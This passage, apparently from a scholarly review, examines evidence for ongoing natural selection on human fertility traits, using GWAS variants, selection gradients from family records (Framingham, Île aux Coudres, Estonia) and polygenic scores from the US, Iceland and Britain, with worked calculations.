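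### How much one variant matters

Mathieson and colleagues found effects of 0.012 to 0.025 children per copy of a variant. People in the UK Biobank sample used in *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* had 1.8 children on average, or 45 children per 25 people. If a variant in the middle of the range adds about 0.02 children per copy, 25 people with two copies each would have 46.

Dividing each effect by the average of 1.8 gives the selection coefficient, the proportional advantage of one version of a variant (an allele) over the other. It ranges from 0.67 to 1.4 per cent.

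Suppose an allele has a frequency of 50 per cent and an advantage of 1 per cent. For every 100 copies of the other allele that reach the next generation, 101 copies of this one do, so its frequency rises to 101/201, or 50.25 per cent. If the advantage lasted, the allele would need about 40 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach 60 per cent.

The effect on birth rates is even smaller. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so if an allele that adds 0.018 children per copy rises in frequency by 0.0025, average family size increases by 2 × 0.0025 × 0.018, or 0.00009 children. Together, 34 such variants would increase it by only 0.003 children per generation.

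The known variants account for too little of the inherited variation for this to be an estimate of the full response to selection. Family size in UK Biobank has a standard deviation of 1.2. A variant at 50 per cent frequency explains 0.005 per cent of the variation if it adds 0.012 children per copy, and 0.02 per cent if it adds 0.025. The 34 signals for number of children therefore explain less than 1 per cent together. If SNP heritability is 10 per cent or more, most of it must come from hundreds or thousands of variants whose effects have so far been too small to detect individually.

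### What the variants do

Some of the variants affect the body's ability to reproduce. Mathieson and colleagues found loci associated with puberty, sex hormones, menopause and endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. Variants in one gene, *ARHGAP27*, were linked to having more children but fewer reproductive years.

This kind of biology probably doesn't explain most of the inherited variation, judging by a direct study of infertility. *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits* (Venkatesh, Wittemans and colleagues, 2025) compared up to 42,629 infertile women with 740,619 others, and 10,886 infertile men with almost a million others. SNP heritability was below 10 per cent for every type of infertility and only about 1 per cent for men. Female infertility had a genetic correlation of 0.59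 with endometriosis but no reliable genetic correlation with reproductive hormones. The heritability estimates and the hormone correlations may both be too low. The share of women with a diagnosis ranged from 0.9 per cent in the Icelandic data to 11.7 per cent in the Finnish, so the study probably counted some infertile women as fertile, and many of the hormone samples came from women at or past menopause.

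This study also included some people of non-European ancestry, whereas Mathieson and colleagues' sample was entirely European. The variants found in Europeans may not have the same effects in South Korea or China, since their effects differ even between Western countries.

The timing of births seems to matter more than fecundity, and to depend largely on behaviour. *Complex genetics of female fertility* reports a genetic correlation of 0.86 between age at first sex and age at first birth, but only 0.24 between age at first menstruation and age at first birth. One variant on chromosome 3 is associated with later puberty but earlier sex, an earlier first birth and more children, so it is unlikely to act by making the body mature faster. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* also reports a genetic correlation of 0.81 between length of education and age at first birth.

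Even a gene with an obvious role in reproduction, such as *ESR1*, may act through behaviour. The *ESR1* variants associated with age at first birth are unrelated to the variants in the same region that influence puberty. In Mathieson and colleagues' scan, the largest effect on childlessness was near *CADM2*, where each copy of the variant changed the odds by about 5 per cent. *Estimating direct and indirect genetic effects on offspring phenotypes* notes that earlier studies had linked *CADM2* to age at first sex and number of sexual partners.

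Genetic variants may also affect family size by influencing whether people find a partner. Abdellaoui, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Life without sex*, studied 405,117 people in UK Biobank, of whom about 1 per cent had never had sex. The SNP heritability of never having had sex was 17 per cent in men and 14 per cent in women. People who have never had sex make up only about 4 per cent of the childless in this sample, so the trait can explain little of the variation in family size by itself. But it had a genetic correlation of 0.65 in men and 0.68 in women with childlessness among people who *have* had sex. The inherited traits that make people less likely ever to have a sexual partner also seem to make those who do have one less likely to become parents.

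Variants associated with sexlessness also tended to go with more education and higher income and intelligence (correlations of around 0.5), with autism, and with less use of alcohol and drugs. Some people may put studies or work before relationships, and others may find relationships difficult or not want sex at all. Abdellaoui and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

None of these scans measured how many children people wanted. A variant that strengthens the desire for children could appear in them as an effect on age at first birth, childlessness or family size. The variants therefore can't show whether selection is acting on that desire or on something else that leads people to have children.

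### Has selection favoured the same variants before?

Ancient DNA and patterns in living people's genomes can show which variants selection favoured in the past. If these differ from the variants linked to larger families today, a variant's advantage may have changed along with the environment.

One possible example is an infertility locus near the gene *EBAG9*. The version that raises women's risk of infertility appears to have become more common through selection over the past 2,000 to 3,000 years. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that it may have helped the immune system respond to infection. If so, it once raised fitness by keeping children alive, but in a country where nearly every child survives, only its harm to fertility would remain.

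Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the frequency of an allele associated with sexlessness fell from 87 per cent in Europeans who lived 10,000 to 12,000 years ago to 56 per cent in those who lived in the past 2,000 years. They consider this consistent with long-running selection against the allele, though they urge caution. Selection through sexlessness is an unlikely cause. The fall would require a reproductive disadvantage of about 0.5 per cent per generation. If the allele raised the chance of never having sex by a tenth, from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, its disadvantage would be only 0.1 per cent. Farmers and later herders also migrated into Europe during this period and replaced much of its earlier population, which can change allele frequencies without selection.

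The best example of continuing selection is in the *FADS1* and *FADS2* genes. Mathieson and colleagues compared their loci with scans for past selection and found an allele there that has been under selection for thousands of years and still is. The *FADS* genes help the body make long-chain fatty acids, which have roles in immunity and brain development, according to *FADS genetic and metabolomic analyses identify the ∆5 desaturase (FADS1) step*. *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* reports signs of past selection in African populations too. Diet is a common explanation, since people who eat little meat or fish have to make more of these fatty acids themselves. It is less clear why the allele would still affect family size in well-fed populations.

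An allele can remain under selection for that long without becoming universal. With a steady advantage of 1 per cent, it takes about 440 generations, or 13,000 years, to rise in frequency from 10 to 90 per cent.

Mathieson and colleagues describe the *FADS* allele as a unique example of a variant under selection both in the past and today. Scans for past selection mostly detect large changes at single variants, so they could easily have missed weak selection at the other loci. But the lack of overlap may also arise because many of these variants had little effect on family size until people could choose how many children to have.

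## Measuring selection from records of births and traits

Researchers can measure selection without DNA data if they know people's traits and how many children they had. Parish registers, population registers and long medical studies hold this information for whole generations. If the records also show how people are related, researchers can estimate whether the traits are changing genetically.

### Calculating a selection gradient

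The standard method comes from a 1983 paper by the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold. It has three steps.

1. Divide each person's number of children by the average for people born at about the same time. This gives relative fitness, which averages 1 in every cohort.
2. Express the trait in standard deviations above or below the cohort's mean.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts relative fitness from the trait. Its slope is the linear selection gradient, β.

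Five hypothetical mothers from one cohort have a mean age at first birth of 26, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and an average of two children.

| Mother | Age at first birth | Standard deviations from mean | Children | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 24 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 26 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 28 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 32 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

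To find the slope, multiply each mother's figure in the third column by her relative fitness minus 1, then take the average:

β = (−0.75 + 0 + 0 − 0.25 − 0.75) / 5 = −0.35

A mother who starts one standard deviation (four years) later therefore has 0.7 fewer children, which is 35 per cent of the average. Multiplying β by the standard deviation gives the selection differential, −1.4 years. Counting each mother once per child gives the same answer, because it lowers the mean age from 26 to 24.6.

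Dividing by the cohort's average matters because changes in fertility over time can be mistaken for selection. During the baby boom, American women had more children than their mothers' generation and had them at younger ages. Pooling the two generations would make early births appear linked to large families, even if the two were unrelated among women born in the same years.

A straight line can't describe a trait for which the middle is best. Researchers therefore add a squared term:

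relative fitness = a + βz + ½γz²

Here z is the trait in standard deviations, a is a constant, and γ is the quadratic gradient. If γ is negative, fitness falls towards the extremes, which biologists call stabilising selection. The classic example is birth weight in the mid-twentieth century, when babies of about seven pounds were the least likely to die. For the five mothers, γ is about −0.05, so their line is nearly straight.

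When a regression includes several traits, each gradient describes the effect of one trait with the others held constant. This separates the effect of a late first birth from that of long schooling, for example, but it works only for recorded traits. Moorad (2024), in *Measuring Selection for Quantitative Traits in Human Populations*, warns that a missing trait that affects both fitness and the measured trait will distort the gradient. For example, poor health could delay a woman's first birth and also limit how many children she has. Biologists can check for this by experiment in plants or animals, but not in people.

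Childless people are another difficulty, because they have no age at first birth. Moorad handles traits that only some people can have by giving everyone else the average value and adding a second trait that records who has a real value. Many studies of birth timing leave childless people out, so they measure selection only among parents.

Moorad also prefers a measure of fitness that accounts for the timing of births. It multiplies each birth by e^(−rx), where x is the parent's age and r is the population's yearly growth rate. In a growing population, early births count for more. In a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, a birth at 35 counts for about 10 per cent more than a birth at 25, because the later child makes up a larger share of a smaller population. The correction is usually small. Among women born in Utah between 1830 and 1894, when the population was growing fast, the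 correlation between this measure and the number of children was 0.978 or higher.

### Predicting evolution in Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and later added their children and grandchildren. *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (Byars, Ewbank and colleagues, 2009) used its data to predict how the town's women would evolve. The analysis started with 2,238 women, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. The researchers combined the selection gradients with estimates of how strongly daughters resemble their mothers, and allowed for genes that affect more than one trait.

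The biologist Jerry Coyne listed their predictions for ten generations, or about 300 years, in Why Evolution Is True's *Are humans still evolving?* (2009).

| Trait | Predicted change after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Age at first birth | from 26.18 to 25.74 years |
| Age at menopause | 0.8 years later |
| Height | 2.1 cm shorter |
| Weight | 1.4 per cent heavier |
| Total cholesterol | from 224 to 216 mg per 100 ml |
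| Systolic blood pressure | 1.9 per cent lower |

Some of these associations have a plausible biological cause. Stephen Stearns, one of the researchers, told Time that women with very low body fat don't ovulate, which could explain why slightly plump women had more children.

The predicted change in age at first birth is only 16 days per generation. A later analysis allows a rough check. Wang, Byars and Stearns (2013), in *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham*, estimated heritability among women at 0.18 for age at first birth and 0.09 for number of children, with a genetic correlation of −0.40 between the two. The women averaged 2.38 children, with a standard deviation of 1.59, and age at first birth had a standard deviation of 4.81 years. The predicted response per generation is

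−0.40 × √(0.18 × 0.09) × (1.59 / 2.38) × 4.81 = −0.16 years

This gives a predicted response of two months, nearly four times the original prediction. However, number of children had almost no heritability among Framingham men. If selection acts only on mothers' genes, the response is half as large, because children get half their genes from their fathers. The genetic correlation also has a standard error of 0.35, so the true response could be several months or zero.

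Byars and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of genes from those of culture. Daughters of young mothers may have children early because that is what they grew up with. Data on more distant relatives would help distinguish the two, but the Framingham family trees average only about one generation deep. The study also recorded every family of five or more children as five, which hides some of the differences between the largest families.

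### Looking for genetic change in a family tree

A prediction for the year 2309 is hard to check, but old records let researchers look for genetic change that has already happened. The best-known attempt uses records from Île aux Coudres, a 34-square-kilometre island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Thirty families settled there between 1720 and 1773. Their descendants mostly married each other, and the church recorded their births, marriages and deaths.

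Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection*, studied women who married between 1800 and 1939 on Île aux Coudres, Quebec, where couples did not use birth control. Over those 140 years, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and the number of children surviving to age 15 rose by three or four per woman.

Selection strongly favoured women who started having children early. Milot and colleagues reported a gradient of −0.486, with reproductive success measured in standard deviations. The gradient is roughly −0.33 on the usual scale, which measures reproductive success relative to the mean. Women who started early also tended to stop early, which offset part of the advantage.

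To find out whether the population had changed genetically, the researchers estimated each woman's breeding value, which is how far the additive effects of her genes shift her age at first birth above or below the average. They couldn't observe this directly, so they used a statistical model to predict it from her own age at first birth and those of her relatives. A woman whose sisters, aunts and cousins all had their first child early probably carries variants that favour early births. If the average breeding value falls from one cohort to the next, the population has probably changed genetically.

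Some couples in the registers have long gaps between births. They may have had trouble conceiving, or may have left the island for a while and had children elsewhere. The researchers therefore ran the analysis twice, with and without these couples.

| | All 572 women | 363 women without long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of age at first birth | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Heritability of number of surviving children | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
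| Genetic correlation between the two | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Genetic change in age at first birth | −2.95 years | −1.74 years |
| Probability of so strong a trend from chance alone | 0.009 | 0.058 |

Genes would then account for about three quarters of the four-year fall, or a little over two fifths. *The Biodemography of Fertility* cites only a decrease of around three years. Newswire.ca's *Study published in Nature Communications*, which announced a follow-up on the same island, puts the genetic share at one third.

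The last row of the table concerns genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs when some people happen to have more surviving children than others. Drift is strong in small populations. If two or three of the founding families carried variants for early births and had more surviving children because they had good land, the average breeding value would fall without any selection on age at first birth. Milot and colleagues simulated this by passing random breeding values down the real family tree a thousand times. In the full dataset, fewer than 1 per cent of the simulations produced a trend as strong as the estimated one, compared with nearly 6 per cent in the smaller dataset.

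The effects of upbringing can also be mistaken for genetic change. The model includes a term for what sisters share from growing up together, which explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. But, as with Fisher's peerage families, a custom that mothers pass to daughters, such as marrying young, can look like genetic inheritance among more distant relatives too. Milot and colleagues reply that the term for sisters should have captured at least part of such a custom's effect. This argument has some merit, but age at first birth on the island was very closely correlated with age at marriage (0.90 in one dataset and 0.98 in the other), and families had many ways to influence when a daughter married.

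Economic change is another possible explanation. The island ran out of unclaimed land around 1790, and for the next 80 years many young people had to leave. After 1870, work on ships and docks let sons support a family without a farm, which could have allowed earlier marriages. The researchers included year of marriage in their model to remove such trends. They also point out that better nutrition should have improved children's survival, but survival was no higher at the end of the period than at the beginning.

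The estimated change also looks too large for selection to have caused all of it. Applied to all 572 women, the calculation used above for Framingham gives a response of about 0.35 years per generation, or 1.6 years over four and a half generations, which is little more than half of the estimated 2.95 years. For the smaller dataset, it gives less than 0.4 years, compared with an estimate of 1.74. Uncertainty about the heritability of the number of surviving children may explain these gaps, but drift or family custom could also have produced part of the trend. Some genetic change towards earlier births probably occurred on Île aux Coudres, and the estimate of one third is more plausible than three quarters.

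### Different selection on different groups

Selection among island farmers without contraception is a poor guide to selection in a modern country. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) uses the national population register to cover people born between 1925 and 1977 who lived to at least 15. These are its selection gradients for age at first birth.

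| Education | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Secondary | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Vocational | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Tertiary | −0.14 | −0.18 |

Cohorts in the study averaged between 1.5 and 2 children. Starting to have children one standard deviation later therefore meant about half a child fewer for a woman with only primary education, and about a quarter of a child fewer for a graduate. The best-educated mothers had the shortest intervals between births, so graduates may lose less because they catch up. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found that selection was similarly concentrated among poorer and less educated people in British genetic data.

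The Estonian gradients do not include childless people. Genetic variants associated with a later first birth also predict childlessness, so total selection against late births is probably stronger than the table shows.

Meitern and Hõrak found even stronger selection for a late last birth, with gradients of 0.22 to 0.38 among women. Part of this is arithmetic, because each additional child makes a mother's last birth later. Their result for birth spacing, which appears to favour intermediate intervals, has a similar weakness. They divided the time between a parent's first and last births by the number of children, which gives parents of one child an interval of zero. Some of the apparent selection against short intervals may therefore just be the effect of having only one child.

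Selection on education ran in opposite directions in the two sexes. Women with primary education averaged 2.14 children and female graduates 1.74, while men with primary education averaged 1.64 and male graduates 1.98. The male pattern became clear only among men born since the 1950s. In 1989, under the Soviet system, graduates earned 8 per cent more than the average wage. The market economy of the 1990s made men's schooling far more valuable, and Meitern and Hõrak think it also made educated men more attractive as husbands.

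The figures for men are less reliable than those for women, because the register links a child to its father only if the mother names him. If the missing fathers are mostly men with little schooling, as Meitern and Hõrak suspect, the true difference among men is smaller.

Sons and daughters inherit the same genetic variants, so selection for schooling in men would largely cancel out selection against it in women if both acted on the same genes. DNA studies suggest that the two may not cancel out. In Iceland, variants associated with longer education were also associated with having fewer children, even among men, although men's schooling itself was not.

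### Why first births come later when selection favours early ones

Selection for earlier births appears in Framingham, on Île aux Coudres and at every level of education in Estonia. Yet in most rich countries women now have their first child later than their mothers did.

Much of the explanation is that the environment acts faster than selection, as in South Korea. In the Estonian records, women's average age at first birth fell until the cohort born in 1965 and then rose, while the direction of selection stayed the same. The Soviet state distributed housing, and having a baby improved a young couple's chance of getting a flat. When that system ended, couples lost this reason to start early. Among female graduates, the average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977.

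If age at first birth has a heritability of 0.15 and a standard deviation of five years, the graduates' gradient of −0.14 would lower the average age at first birth by about 0.1 years per generation. Among graduates born between 1966 and 1977, the average rose by that much for every five months later they were born.

Height can also change much faster through environment than through selection. Coyne notes in *Are we still evolving?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) that average height in Japan has risen by more than 11 cm since 1900 because of better food and medical care. By comparison, selection in Framingham would take ten generations to make women 2 cm shorter.

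Another possible explanation is that selection acts mostly on the part of the trait that people don't inherit, so β is strongly negative but the trait evolves little. British and Dutch data from Tropf and colleagues allow a rough test. In these data, common variants accounted for about a fifth of the correlation between late first births and small families. If selection acted equally on the inherited and non-inherited parts of the trait, that share should be close to the heritability of age at first birth, which was 15 per cent. The error is large, but there is no sign that selection acts less on the inherited part.

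Opposing effects in men and women don't explain the mismatch either. Such effects could hold back the evolution of schooling, but in Estonia both men and women who had their first child early tended to have more children. Bolund, Bouwhuis and colleagues (2013) reported in *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* that selection for an early first birth was stronger in women than in men in pre-industrial Finland.

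Finland is also the hardest case to explain, because the mismatch there is much older than contraception or mass education. Age at first birth stayed relatively high for 350 years (up to 12 generations), even though selection favoured early births and the trait had a strong genetic correlation with fitness. Circumstances may have worked against selection there as well. An earlier Finnish study by Pettay and colleagues, summarised by Meitern and Hõrak, found that selection for early births was strongest among the poorest women, yet these women had their first child latest. Pettay and colleagues suggest that they waited because they could not afford many children.

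In that society a woman's fitness also depended heavily on mortality. Evolutionary theory predicts that high mortality strengthens selection for early births, because people who wait may die before having children. Even on Île aux Coudres, where mortality was lower than elsewhere in Quebec for much of the period, women had an average of 7.0 children, of whom 5.1 reached age 15. Nearly all children born in rich countries today live to that age.

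As survival came to matter less to selection than the number of births, the genes that influence how early people have children may have changed. To have children early, a Finnish farmer's daughter in 1780 needed to be healthy and well fed, and her family needed enough money for her to marry. Estonian graduates born in 1977 could have had a child at 22 but usually chose to wait. *The Biodemography of Fertility* cites Kirk and colleagues' argument that psychological and social traits now matter more to the timing and number of births than they once did. If so, selection has favoured early births for centuries without consistently favouring the same genes.

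## Measuring selection with polygenic scores

Researchers can use DNA data to look for genetic change without inferring it from family trees. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries that are linked to a trait, each weighted by its estimated effect in a GWAS. If people with high scores have more children than people with low scores, the next generation will have a higher average score.

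Most of this research concerns scores for education. Schooling is easy to record, so early GWAS of it were unusually large, and people who study longer tend to have children later.

### The covariance rule

Researchers first rescale the score (s) so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As with measured traits, they then fit a line that predicts relative fitness (w), which averages 1, from the score. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of s. Since the variance of s is 1, the slope equals the covariance:

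slope = Cov(w, s) = E(ws) − E(w)E(s) = E(ws) − 1 × 0 = E(ws)

E(ws) is the average score weighted by each person's number of children. A child inherits a random half of each parent's variants, so its expected score is the average of its parents' scores. The slope is therefore the expected average score of the next generation, in standard deviations.

Take a population of two women and two men:

| Person | Score | Children | Relative fitness | Score × relative fitness |
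|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Beth | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carl | −1 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column averages −0.25. We can check this using the children's expected scores. Suppose Anna has two children with Carl and one with Dan, and Beth has one with Dan. The children's expected scores are −1, −1, 0 and 1, which also average −0.25. In real populations the slopes are closer to 0.03.

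The rule is called the Robertson–Price identity, after Alan Robertson, who derived it for dairy cattle, and the same George Price who reinterpreted Fisher's theorem. It assumes no new mutations and that nearly all children survive. Unlike the breeder's equation, it doesn't require an estimate of heritability, because the score is calculated from genes.

The rule also holds even if the score has no effect on family size. Suppose variants for red hair are common in a region where people have large families by custom. Those variants will become more common in the country as a whole, even though red hair doesn't affect fertility. As Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui put it, "natural selection is a matter of correlation not causation". But the cause still matters for forecasts, because an increase that depends on a local custom will stop when the custom does.

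### Results from the United States, Iceland and Britain

Jonathan Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, applied the rule to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. He tested scores for seven traits in people of European ancestry. Only education showed clear evidence of selection, and people with higher education scores had fewer children. He found weak evidence of selection for later first menstruation, and no clear evidence of selection on body mass index, height, blood glucose, cholesterol or schizophrenia.

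Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used a much larger sample, covering a substantial share of Iceland's population. Women had 0.084 fewer children, and men 0.054 fewer, for each standard deviation increase in the education score. Dividing these figures by the average number of children (2.84 for women and 2.73 for men) makes them comparable with the American slopes.

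Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 scores for 409,629 British people in UK Biobank and tested them on the 348,595 who were old enough to have completed their families. After weighting the sample to resemble the British population, they found selection on 23 of the scores.

| Study | People | Slope for the education score |
|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp | 3,416 women and 2,571 men in the US, born 1931–53 | −0.033 (women), −0.031 (men) |
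| Kong and colleagues | 58,560 women and 50,560 men in Iceland, born 1910–75 | −0.030 (women), −0.020 (men) |
| Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui | 348,595 people in Britain, born before 1970 | −0.030 (both sexes) |

The close agreement is partly coincidence, because the studies used scores of different accuracy. In Britain, selection also favoured higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD; 0.026), ever having smoked (0.023), body mass index (0.018) and depression (0.015). It favoured lower scores for cognitive ability (−0.014) and height (−0.009).

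All these slopes describe one generation, so they can't show whether selection continues in the same direction. Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016) made this objection to Beauchamp's study. The post added that researchers would have to count the participants' grandchildren, and that "nobody is going to do that".

In *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) estimated selection using 68 polygenic scores for 8,827 white participants in the survey that Beauchamp had used. For the participants' parents, they used each participant's number of siblings, which shows how many children the parents had. For the participants' children, they divided each participant's number of grandchildren by their number of children.

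Only five of the 68 scores showed clear selection individually: age at first birth, education, self-rated health, ADHD and ever having smoked. The pattern across all 68 was stronger. Scores more strongly associated with longer schooling were also more strongly associated with having fewer children, with a correlation of −0.83. The correlation was weaker for the parents' generation (−0.32) and the children's (−0.43). Some weakening was likely anyway, because such data can't include childless people in the parents' generation and a grandparent's score is only a rough guide to a parent's.

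Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also used siblings to study the previous generation in Britain, and most scores had slopes in the same direction in both generations. This is some evidence that the same genes stay favoured for several generations, which is the third of the four tests.

It is unclear whether selection on the education score continued among Americans born later. In Beauchamp's youngest cohort, born between 1948 and 1953, the slopes were −0.001 for women and 0.012 for men, but the standard errors were so large (0.025 and 0.031) that the usual slope of −0.03 is also possible. *The Bell Curve Revisited* (Conley and Domingue, 2016), which used the same survey, found little evidence that the education score was becoming a stronger predictor of family size. In Britain, the slopes for eight scores, including education, were larger among people born after 1950.

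### Genetic change across birth cohorts

The Icelandic data also let researchers compare the predicted change with the change between people born in different years. Kong and colleagues first extended the covariance rule to include the timing of births:

change per year = b/(ac) − d × ln(a/2)/c²

Here a is the average number of children, b is the effect of the score on that number, c is the average age at which people have children, and d is the effect of the score on that age. For women, a = 2.84, b = −0.084, c = 27.5 and d = 0.46, which give −0.00108 for the first term and −0.00021 for the second. Averaging the totals for women and men gives a predicted decline of 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

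The second term, like Moorad's correction for the timing of births, counts against late births only when the population is growing. It is zero when women average exactly two children. If Icelandic women averaged 1.5 children and nothing else changed, it would be +0.00017, slightly favouring people who wait.

The researchers then calculated the average score by year of birth for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. It fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade, but this overstates the decline between generations. People with high education scores tend to live longer, so those with low scores were more likely to have died before the study could recruit them. Among people born since 1940, few of whom had died, the score fell by 0.012 per decade, with a standard error of 0.0024, which agrees with the prediction. The score for height showed no trend.

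Kong and colleagues provide better evidence of genetic change than the Île aux Coudres estimates because they measured the variants instead of inferring them from relatives. The change they found is small, about 0.06 standard deviations between people born in 1940 and those born in 1990.

A cohort's average score can change for reasons other than fertility. In *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (2026), Martin-Bassols, Biroli and colleagues found that people born after the service began in July 1948 had lower scores for education and higher scores for depression and some diseases, with differences of up to 0.075 standard deviations. The largest difference is as much as selection through family size would produce in two or three generations at the British rate. The researchers attribute the differences to better care saving infants who would otherwise have died.

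Lower infant mortality can't easily explain the largest differences. About 34 in every 1,000 babies in England and Wales died before their first birthday in 1948. Even if the new service had saved all of them, their average score would have had to differ from everyone else's by more than two standard deviations to shift the whole cohort's average by 0.075. Fewer miscarriages may have contributed, but so may changes in who had children after the war or in who later volunteered for research.

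A recent study from Taiwan compared 509,817 genetic variants in 72,635 Han Chinese people aged 24 to 70, according to the Russian news report *Учёные нашли в ДНК современных людей следы продолжающейся эволюции* (Antipov, 2026). It found 168 variants whose frequency differed between generations by more than chance would explain. Most were linked to disease and were becoming rarer. The study provides useful evidence from outside Europe and North America, but a difference between age groups does not by itself show that family size caused it.

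### How noise hides selection

A polygenic score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait. GWAS estimate the effect of each variant imprecisely and miss many rare ones. The Icelandic education score explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling, while Kong and colleagues assumed that the full genetic component explains 30 per cent. The errors in a score have nothing to do with family size, so they dilute the slope. Researchers correct for this with

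true slope = measured slope × √(h²/R²)

where R² is the share of the trait's variation that the score explains. For Iceland the correction is √(30/3.74), or 2.8. The full genetic component of education would then be falling by 0.028 standard deviations per decade instead of 0.010.

For a result in years of schooling, the correction factor is h²/R² rather than its square root, because the full genetic component falls by more standard deviations than the score does and each of those standard deviations corresponds to more schooling. Beauchamp's estimate therefore depends heavily on the correction. His scores alone imply a loss of about one week of schooling per generation. With a heritability of 40 per cent, the loss becomes 1.3 months for women (interval 0.5 to 2.1) and 1.5 months for men (interval 0.3 to 2.9).

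The correction assumes that variants missing from the score affect family size in the same way as those in it. Kong and colleagues tested this by using a smaller GWAS to build a weaker score, which explained 2.52 per cent of the variation in schooling. The formula predicts that selection on the better score should look 1.22 times as strong as on the weaker one, and it did. But both scores consist of common variants and explain only a small part of the heritability, so the test doesn't show whether rare variants behave the same way.

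Hugh-Jones and Edwards also applied the correction to health and personality. Their corrected estimate for cognitive performance was −0.055 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.6 IQ points. Several other traits, including asthma, depressive symptoms, self-rated health and age at first birth, had larger estimates than education or cognitive performance. Genes for early births may therefore be spreading faster than genes for less schooling. The confidence intervals are wide, and Hugh-Jones and Edwards call the figures "best guesses only".

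### Why earning power might reduce family size

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the British pattern with an economic theory of fertility from the 1960s. A person who can earn more can afford more children, which economists call the income effect. But that person also gives up more pay for every hour spent on childcare, which is the substitution effect. Variants that raise earning power will become rarer if the substitution effect is larger, and more common if the income effect is larger.

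In the simplest version of their model, a person earns a wage W and each child takes up a share b of their working time. With N children, income is Y = (1 − bN)W. People choose N to maximise

u(Y) + aN

where a is how much they want children and u(Y) is how much they value income. Each extra pound is worth less to someone who already has a lot of them. A higher wage changes the appeal of another child by

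−b u′(Y) − bY u″(Y)

The first term is the substitution effect. The second is the income effect, which is positive because u″ is negative.

If each child takes a quarter of a person's time, a is 0.63 and u(Y) is three times the cube root of Y, then the best number of children is 4 − √W. Raising the wage from 1 to 2 lowers this number from 3 to about 2.6, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the number only from 2 to about 1.8. The same wage increase therefore reduces family size less among people who already earn well.

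Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui use the full model to predict stronger selection among people with low incomes or little education, among single parents, whose time is scarcer, and among people who start having children early. All these predictions hold in Britain. The typical score had a slope several times larger in the lowest income group than in the highest.

The researchers chose the model to explain patterns they had already found in the British data, so the British results are not an independent test of it. The American data provide a fairer test. Hugh-Jones and Edwards counted how many of their 68 scores showed stronger selection in the group where the theory predicts it, compared with the 34 expected by chance alone.

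| Group with stronger predicted selection | Britain | United States (scores out of 68, with 95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | Held | 49 (41 to 57) |
| Unmarried, or without a partner | Held | 43 (35 to 51) |
| Younger when they had their first child | Held | 42 (30 to 54) |
| Less education | Held | 33 (20 to 46) |

In the United States, the prediction for income held, the one for marriage only just held, and the one for education failed. The result for younger parents is inconclusive. The American sample is small, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards think it would have shown differences as large as those in Britain. They suggest that American class differences may partly follow race, which a study of white participants can't detect, or that the smaller American welfare state changed the pattern.

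In both countries, variants linked to earning power went with fewer children, which is the theory's most basic prediction. But any theory in which educated people have fewer children predicts the same. In Britain, how long people stayed in education accounted for 38 per cent of the selection on the main education score, and a median of 25 per cent across the scores that could be analysed. Better measures of earning power might account for more.

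The Icelandic results also suggest that schooling is only part of the explanation. Among women with only the compulsory ten years of education, those who scored one standard deviation higher still had 0.079 fewer children on average. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

*Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* offers some support for this idea. Delay discounting is a preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later. In this 2026 study, people with high polygenic scores for it had less schooling and had their first child earlier. They also had slightly more children, but this association was not statistically significant in either sex. The paper reports that the score explains 2 per cent of the variation in women's number of children, but its test statistic implies a figure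 closer to 0.1 per cent.

### The importance of early births

Selection on these scores works mainly through the age at which people start having children. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared women in Britain who had their first child at the same age, the relationship between score and number of children reversed for 18 of the 33 scores. Among women who became mothers at 22 or later, variants linked to education and earnings tended to go with more children, not fewer.

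Kong and colleagues found something similar in Iceland, where the education score had no clear association with family size among mothers who had their first child at the same age. The association between the score and family size also disappeared when the researchers excluded births to mothers aged 21 or younger, who had 18 per cent of the children in the study. Women with high scores had fewer children between 22 and 30, but made up for it after 30.

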